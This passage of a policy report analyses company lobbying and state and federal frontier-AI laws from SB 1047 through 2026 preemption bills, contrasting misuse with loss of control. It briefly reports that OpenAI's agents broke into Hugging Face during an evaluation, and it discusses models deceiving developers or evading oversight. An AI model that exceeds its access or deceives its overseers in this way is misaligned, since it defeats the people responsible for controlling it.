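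Google and Meta had raised objections earlier. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites an Assembly committee analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would discourage developers from keeping their technology open-source by making them liable for scenarios they could not prevent, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). By late August, Meta was also saying the bill threatened to make California unfavorable for AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

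Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written but would support it with a long list of amendments. It named two dangers, large-scale misuse and AI systems that act "autonomously in destructive ways". On August 21, after the Assembly had adopted some of the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Amodei did not ask the governor to sign. He wrote repeatedly about catastrophic misuse and left out the earlier warning about autonomous systems, so even the frontier developer most favorable to the bill presented it mainly as a defense against misuse.

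Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote on his platform X on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill. He described the decision as a tough call and said he had long supported AI regulation.

The investors opposed the bill more broadly. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The letter said the bill could "undermine competition", according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). In a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the bill's thresholds, penalties, "kill switch" and treatment of open-source models. Both firms presented themselves as defenders of start-ups, but Transformer notes that both owned stakes in OpenAI.

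Trade associations began opposing the bill earlier and changed their positions least, and they preferred no bill to a different one. On March 26 a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), opposed a requirement that developers determine a model to be safe before training it. The final bill had no such requirement, but on August 23 the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of clarification could repair the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on August 22, and NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, did so on September 12. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists NetChoice and TechFreedom among the groups that signed another request.

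The associations' letters on SB 1047 are not a reliable guide to each member's views. Transformer reports that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to associations that did. It adds that members need not agree with every position their association takes. Anthropic, for example, expressed a different view in its August letter.

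### The bill's supporters

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who, according to The Markup (2024), believed that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction and that employees were best placed to guard against this. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that employees of three companies that objected to the bill signed a letter supporting it. A poll put public support at 77%, but it came from a sponsor of the bill, and the wording of such questions can affect the answers.

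Loss of control was a major concern for several of these supporters, but Wiener tended to stress misuse. He told KQED that the bill dealt with harms people were already trying to cause, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that this was not science fiction. He had reason to say so, since Todd O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress' policy director, dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies" and compared it to *The Terminator* in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Such mockery may have made loss of control awkward for politicians to discuss, but Wiener still chose which examples to use.

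### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee agreed to major changes in mid-August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated August 19 and 22. The table compares the final text with descriptions of the July version in letters from Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz.

| Change | Who had asked for it | Effect on loss-of-control provisions |
|---|---|---|
| No criminal penalty for perjury in safety statements | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Little direct effect |
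| "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic objected to prescriptive standards; Andreessen Horowitz called the old phrase vague | A less demanding standard for preventing every critical harm |
| Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Weaker enforcement before an accident, though court orders remained possible |
| No Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator | Anthropic | No specialist agency; some of its powers went to an existing one |
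| Shutdown duty limited to models under the developer's control | Andreessen Horowitz raised the problem | No duty to stop published or stolen copies |
| A $10 million floor for fine-tuned models | Anthropic proposed a similar floor; Andreessen Horowitz complained that there was none | Fewer modified models covered |
| Public, redacted safety protocols | Anthropic | More information about how companies planned to keep control |
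| No explicit power to have a model deleted | Anthropic | Loss of the most drastic remedy |

Wiener said he had accepted some of Anthropic's proposals, and Amodei described the result as halfway between the original bill and his company's version. Anthropic had also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers and no customer checks at data centers, but it did not get these changes.

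The amendments kept the clause on autonomous conduct, the shutdown requirement, and the duty to report unrequested behavior. Anthropic had not asked the Assembly to remove any of these. Most of the changes it requested weakened enforcement against misuse and loss of control equally.

Anthropic's preferred method was deterrence. Companies would be free to design their own safeguards, but would share liability if poor safeguards contributed to a catastrophe. The weakness of this method is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *D* the damage and *W* everything the company could pay, then

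expected payment = *p* × (the smaller of *D* and *W*)

If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion in damage, liability could cost it only a tenth of that amount. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing. Deterrence through liability therefore works worst against existential risks, whether the cause is a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that nobody can stop. Rules that a state can enforce before any harm occurs don't have this problem, but Anthropic argued that officials might enforce the wrong ones because developers were still learning which safeguards worked.

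### The opponents' arguments

The best-known argument against the bill was that the law should regulate the use of AI, not its development. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "regulating the technology itself" and compared developers to engine makers held responsible for every dangerous car. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Wiener (2024) had replied on July 1 that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary liability law, and that the large laboratories had promised to do the bill's safety testing voluntarily. Anthropic answered the engine comparison by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product.

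The slogan is a reasonable position on misuse, but it doesn't address loss of control, where there may be no criminal to punish. A legislature that followed it strictly would keep the laws against biological weapons but have no rule for a model that caused the same harm on its own. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce did not discuss the clause on autonomous conduct in their letters. The argument therefore tended to give misuse priority over loss of control, but the letters don't show that its proponents chose it for that reason.

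The objection about open-weight models was partly right. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open software and models, shared the bill's goals but asked Wiener for changes to protect the open-source community. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener told a skeptical audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source. His letter explained that the shutdown duty would not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and the August amendments made that clear.

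Liability was harder to resolve. A developer's safety protocol had to address changes that others might make to a model after release. The bill was unclear about ordinary fine-tuning, because its list of "derivatives" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Since nobody can monitor or recall a published model, the bill could have stopped Meta from releasing one that a closed developer could sell. But no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, according to Wiener, so the bill would not have ended open release at the time.

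The claim that the bill would hurt start-ups was weaker. In an open letter in May, Wiener (2024) had said he was looking for ways to spare small developers and academics, and the $100 million minimum exempted most of them. Andreessen Horowitz answered that some start-ups had raised more than $100 million and that the computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year. But a company can raise that sum without spending it on a single model. Falling prices would also have helped start-ups. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

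Start-ups that build on other companies' models could still have suffered if those companies stopped publishing them. Y Combinator also told founders that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this false because the bill's perjury provision applied only to knowing lies. Andreessen Horowitz countered that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions about risk. The amendments removed the perjury provision, which settled the dispute.

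OpenAI and the trade associations wanted the federal government to act instead. Wiener's bill allowed for that, because it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Amodei agreed that federal action might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress has still passed no general AI safety law. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce had both cited President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump repealed it five months later.

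Opponents also warned that the bill would help China. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that other countries would dominate AI. Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state, since it covered any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz said the text did not limit the bill to those developers and so reached too far beyond the state's borders. That was a serious legal objection, but it weakened the claim that developers would gain by moving. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz estimated how long the bill would delay a model. The bill's cybersecurity rules might also have helped to protect the American lead.

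The last objection, that the science was immature, had the most support outside the industry. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats who worked on AI legislation in Congress, wrote on August 19 that standards and tests for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped". In *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to earlier criticism from House Democrats, the bill's sponsors wrote that it asked only for reasonable care, that many leading laboratories had already promised such tests, and that federal guidance had come out in July. The bill's final text required developers to consider such guidance but not to follow it.

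Both sides had a point. Anthropic acknowledged finding many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It took this as a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to make companies invest in the science. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls could stop a terrorist even if no one can test AI models reliably. Like the investors' alternative, however, they were better suited to preventing misuse, and they would do little about a model that attacked computer systems on its own.

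### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

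Most companies had raised different objections from Newsom's. OpenAI wanted federal regulation, Meta wanted fewer obligations on open-source providers, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered too many models. A law that met Newsom's objection by including small models would have been worse for all three. But one trade association, the California Chamber of Commerce, had made a similar argument on August 23, when it called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because cheaper models could cause critical harm "unchecked".

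Newsom rejected other parts of the opponents' case. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention China, start-ups, liability or open-weight models. But he shared the objection about the science, calling for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and praising federal work on "demonstrable risks". Eight months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a Republican, also used the phrase "demonstrable risks" in his instructions to the federal testing center, so the preference for focusing on risks that tests can already show was evidently not limited to one party.

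Newsom's veto message did not distinguish misuse of AI from loss of control over it. He promised "severe consequences for bad actors", a remedy for misuse, and agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, which could address both risks.

Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. His office counted 17. The legislature had sent him 38 AI bills that session, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the first eight he signed covered issues such as deepfake nudes, digital clones of celebrities and election tampering. His list of the risks legislators had taken up included privacy, threats to critical infrastructure and disruption of the workforce, but not AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. California thus acted on present harms and some misuse that session but rejected its main proposal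 on loss of control.

### Whether industry pressure caused the veto

Newsom also faced pressure from outside the industry. On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, urged him to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed it. Bengio and Hinton, who were at least as prominent as Li, supported it.

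These opponents were not fully independent of the industry. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff regularly consulted companies and venture investors, along with academics, civil society groups and federal agencies. Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of the investors' campaign, describes how Pelosi cited Li and the House members, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. These repeated citations made the opposition appear to have more separate sources than it did. But members of Congress may also have opposed the bill for their own reasons. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended other California laws against federal preemption, and they supported this bill's whistleblower protections.

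Newsom had his own political reasons for the veto. Earlier in September, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had said that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. That objection is closer to the companies' case than the reasons he gave in his veto message. He began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who sees those companies as one of the state's main assets may protect them without being lobbied.

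The votes in the legislature are mixed evidence of the industry's influence. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, but the industry's campaign failed to stop the bill there. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

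The August amendments are the clearest case of company influence under the three-step test. Anthropic listed its requests in a dated letter, the legislature adopted many of them within weeks, and Wiener publicly credited the company. This is strong evidence that Anthropic changed how the bill would be enforced, but not evidence that it changed the ranking of risks, because the main provisions on loss of control survived.

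The case that developers and investors influenced the veto is weaker. OpenAI and the investors wanted the bill stopped or rewritten, and they could reach the governor and the legislature directly. Their campaign probably made the veto politically easier for Newsom. But members of his own party in Congress also opposed the bill, he had said he was concerned for California's AI industry, and his main reason for the veto was one that most companies had not given. None of OpenAI, Google, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz proposed keeping the duties on misuse while dropping those on loss of control.

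The veto still affected the two risks unequally. Existing criminal law continued to cover people who used AI for weapons or cyberattacks, but California had no requirement that developers be able to shut down a dangerous model. Companies could have contributed to that result without wanting it. Newsom apparently did not object to every rule for frontier developers, since he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. Records of his meetings in September 2024, his staff's analysis of the bill and early drafts of the veto message could help show whether the companies tipped his decision.

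## State laws after SB 1047 and the campaign for a single federal rule

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same author. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share much of its wording. All three laws list loss of control among the dangers they cover, but they require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Over the same period, trade associations, investors and the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws with a single federal rule.

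### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom had convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The center, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states.

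New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment with those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

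The table relies mainly on three texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws; the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
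|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments for new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, fees and a yearly independent audit |
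| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Loss of control as a catastrophic risk | Yes: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes, in the same words | Yes, in the same words |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Yes, if it causes "death or bodily injury" | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

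Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. All three define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight".

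If anything, this definition gives more weight to loss of control than to misuse, because weapons are the only kind of misuse it clearly covers. It would probably exclude an attack on the electric grid in which a criminal guided a model step by step, since the model would have had a human supervisor. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model had supplied precise instructions.

The laws also require a large developer's framework to explain how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. But developers write the frameworks they must follow, so a company that promised only to review an alarming test result could comply by reviewing it. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down or forbids them to release one that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have.

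The reporting rules leave a larger gap. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit such deception. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, so whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on whether the agents deceived it in that sense, which is arguable because they were trying to solve the evaluation. The rules leave a similar gap for misuse, because a developer must report the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury.

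The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest fine for a first violation. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in the advocacy newsletter Model Republic, claims that Google and OpenAI were already violating SB 53's requirement that they follow their own safety plans.

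### What companies supported and what lawmakers changed

Several developers that had objected to SB 1047 were friendlier to SB 53. According to Model Republic, Anthropic endorsed the bill and Meta called it a "positive step". OpenAI said it was "really pleased" with a clause that lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own.

OpenAI had asked for more in August 2025, when it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they joined a federal safety agreement or signed the European Union's code of practice. The final clause looks like a partial concession to OpenAI, since it covers only incident reporting and requires an equivalent federal standard. But others also welcomed it, including Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, so OpenAI's request may not have been decisive.

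Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits, which an earlier draft would have imposed from 2030. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis, dates the Assembly's rewrite of the bill to September 5. It lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. These groups accepted a bill with fewer duties than SB 1047, perhaps because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. If the companies' campaign contributed to that veto, it also indirectly weakened SB 53.

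New York's changes are easier to trace because its legislature had already passed a stricter law. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the June 2025 version's duty to prevent unreasonable risk. Willkie (2025) gives its penalties and its test for a reportable incident, and the National Law Review lists some of these incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* covers the new revenue threshold.

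| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | "Appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Follow the developer's own framework |
| Releasing models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, or events such as an escape of model weights or a failure of controls that gave evidence of increased risk | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or a security breach that causes death or injury; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
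| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Mainly computation and its cost | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Loss of control in the definition of harm | Crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention | Similar crimes, plus evading control |

The rewrite made loss of control more prominent in the definition but reduced what developers have to do about it. Under the June version, developers might have had to report a failure of controls even if nobody was hurt.

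New York also shortened a sentence that it shares with California's legislative findings. California's version attributes catastrophic risk to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives loss of control as an example, while New York's version mentions only "catastrophic risks". The change has little legal effect because New York's definitions still include loss of control.

Some companies had wanted changes of this kind. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained on X that the bill appeared to allow fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. The final penalties were a tenth of the original ones. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill outright, and the super PAC that its founders fund later spent heavily against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. After Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and also called for a federal law.

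This does not establish that the companies caused the rewrite. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with California's. Hochul may have wanted the two laws to be consistent. The result also satisfied people who disliked the original bill for different reasons, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, praised her for it. Correspondence between the companies and Hochul's office from late 2025 would show who asked for lower penalties and narrower reporting. Even if the companies did, the changes weakened the rules on weapons as much as those on loss of control.

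New York's RAISE Act kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's SB 53, created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, and allowed that office to consider further reporting requirements. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, cautions that the remaining differences between the laws may affect companies trying to comply with both.

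Illinois went further than California or New York and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Under the Senate's text, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the duty has no equivalent in the other two states. According to the Daily Herald, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them.

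The Illinois text does not show what companies asked for, but they evidently did not prevent a stricter law. An audit could help address the risk of losing control of AI, because the auditor has access to unredacted documents about how a company uses its models internally. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic have supported outside checks in California too, by backing two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state authorize private organizations to certify AI systems and given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A company might support such bills because it wants independent scrutiny or because it wants protection from liability. Support for AB 1405 is better evidence of the first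 motive, since that bill contained no comparable protection. Neither bill, as introduced, singled out loss of control or required a developer to stop a dangerous training run.

Industry pressure therefore did not remove loss of control from these laws. It may well have reduced the duties related to that risk, most visibly through the veto of SB 1047 and the changes to the RAISE Act, but the duties related to misuse shrank too.

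### The case for one rule and the case against it

The usual argument for a single federal rule is that developers sell the same model everywhere, so 50 sets of requirements raise costs without improving safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

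Conflicting state rules may raise costs for a business that uses AI in hiring, lending and medicine, because states regulate those uses differently. This argument for a single federal rule is weaker for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. These laws also let developers meet the state reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, although New York requires copies of the reports and Illinois accepts only a federal rule that includes audits. A federal reporting rule could therefore reduce duplicate paperwork without overriding any of these laws.

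Companies also prefer a federal rule for reasons they mention less often. Lobbying one legislature is easier than fighting bills state by state, and Congress passes few laws. CCIA, a trade association, testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it.

Opponents fear that Congress would block state laws and put little in their place. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" a proposed federal ban in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They worried about unclear wording. If a federal law overrode state rules on "developing" a model, a company could sue over any state rule that required it to change its model, even if the rule was meant to protect users.

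Preemption can also affect how governments rank risks, even when nobody intends it to. If Congress overrode state rules on development without passing its own, protections against loss of control would weaken more than protections against misuse, because states could still punish harmful conduct under ordinary criminal law. In March 2025, Andreessen Horowitz proposed leaving states that role.

### The moratorium and the executive order

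The House of Representatives made the first major attempt to override state AI laws in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. Andreessen Horowitz supported preemption, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* in June that the moratorium was too blunt.

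On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Not all 99 opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, supporters of preemption could not hold a majority in a Congress their own side controlled. The vote left California free to pass SB 53 two months later.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some funding from a federal broadband program. Model Republic describes Sacks as the order's main advocate and author. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, but it gave state legislators a financial reason to hesitate before passing AI laws.

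The order also called for federal legislation that would override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. It proposed no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk, so the legislation would leave states more freedom to address present harms to children than to address misuse or loss of control of frontier models.

### Utah's HB 286

The administration's dispute with Utah in early 2026 helps distinguish the administration's own views from the industry's influence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had introduced HB 286, modeled largely on SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports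 that Fiefia was responding to the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose family says ChatGPT encouraged him.

HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), was stricter on loss of control than any of the three enacted laws. The bill would have made a loss of control reportable if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody was injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have met that test.

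A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent or not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 12 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a memo, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) soon made public. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence rejecting the bill as "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The full House never voted on the bill, and on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

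Sources disagree about whether the House set the bill aside before or after the memo, so it is uncertain whether the memo killed the bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the memo arrived days before the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. The legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) has the House circling it on February 5, a week before the memo. Even if the House acted first, the White House could have influenced that decision, because its officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks and told him that no change would satisfy them, according to Model Republic. In that case, the memo may have kept the House from taking the bill up again.

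There is less evidence of pressure from companies. Neither KUER nor Utah Public Radio names a company that lobbied against HB 286. The documented lobbying came from the bill's supporters. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby and helped Encode commission favorable polling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

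Under the three-step test, this counts as influence by the White House and, on current evidence, not by a company. Sacks warned of a "patchwork" of state laws in much the same terms as the trade associations, but an official who already shares an industry's view can act on it without being lobbied. His background in venture investing may help explain his view. Attributing the memo to a company would require evidence that the company made a request about this bill or persuaded Sacks to adopt his general position.

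The memo also does not show that the administration wanted misuse ranked above loss of control. The administration rejected the whole Utah bill, including the protections for children that Trump's executive order had promised to respect. Sacks had praised Hochul for bringing her state's law closer to SB 53, yet the administration opposed the Utah bill, which already resembled SB 53. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found the security objection inconsistent, because Sacks had also pushed to loosen controls on chip sales to China.

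Some Republicans in the state resisted. Governor Spencer Cox said that states should lead on regulation and that he would get involved if companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, despite the White House's opposition to his bill.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, president of the technology trade group CCIA, welcomed the framework the same day and warned that an overly restrictive approach might face legal challenges.

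Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version.

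The draft still covered loss of control. It required large developers to explain how they managed the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and it allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed overriding state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for AI rules into a ceiling.

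Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main tools the state laws use against loss of control. States could still have protected minors. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support.

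On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would use floor preemption instead, so state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. If *f* is the strictness of the federal rule and *s* that of a state's rule, then

duty under a federal ceiling = *f*

duty under a federal floor = the stricter of *f* and *s*

If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, a ceiling would apply that deadline everywhere. A floor would override California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, so a developer operating nationally would still have to be ready to meet them. A floor would protect people in states without AI laws but give companies little of the uniformity they want.

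The redraft also goes further on loss of control. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would widen incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. The timing is consistent with a response to the incidents of summer 2026 or to the midterm elections, and is hard to explain as a concession to companies that had asked for uniform federal rules.

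Those elections changed the prospects for any federal bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most legislation needs there. Trump would also have to sign a bill unless Congress overrode him, and he had asked for the lightest possible standard. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess why AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on how to respond.

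Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, so new state laws may come before a federal one. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of the existing state frontier AI laws. Trahan had not published the full text of her new version, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January will have to start again.

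## Company influence in the European Union and the United Kingdom

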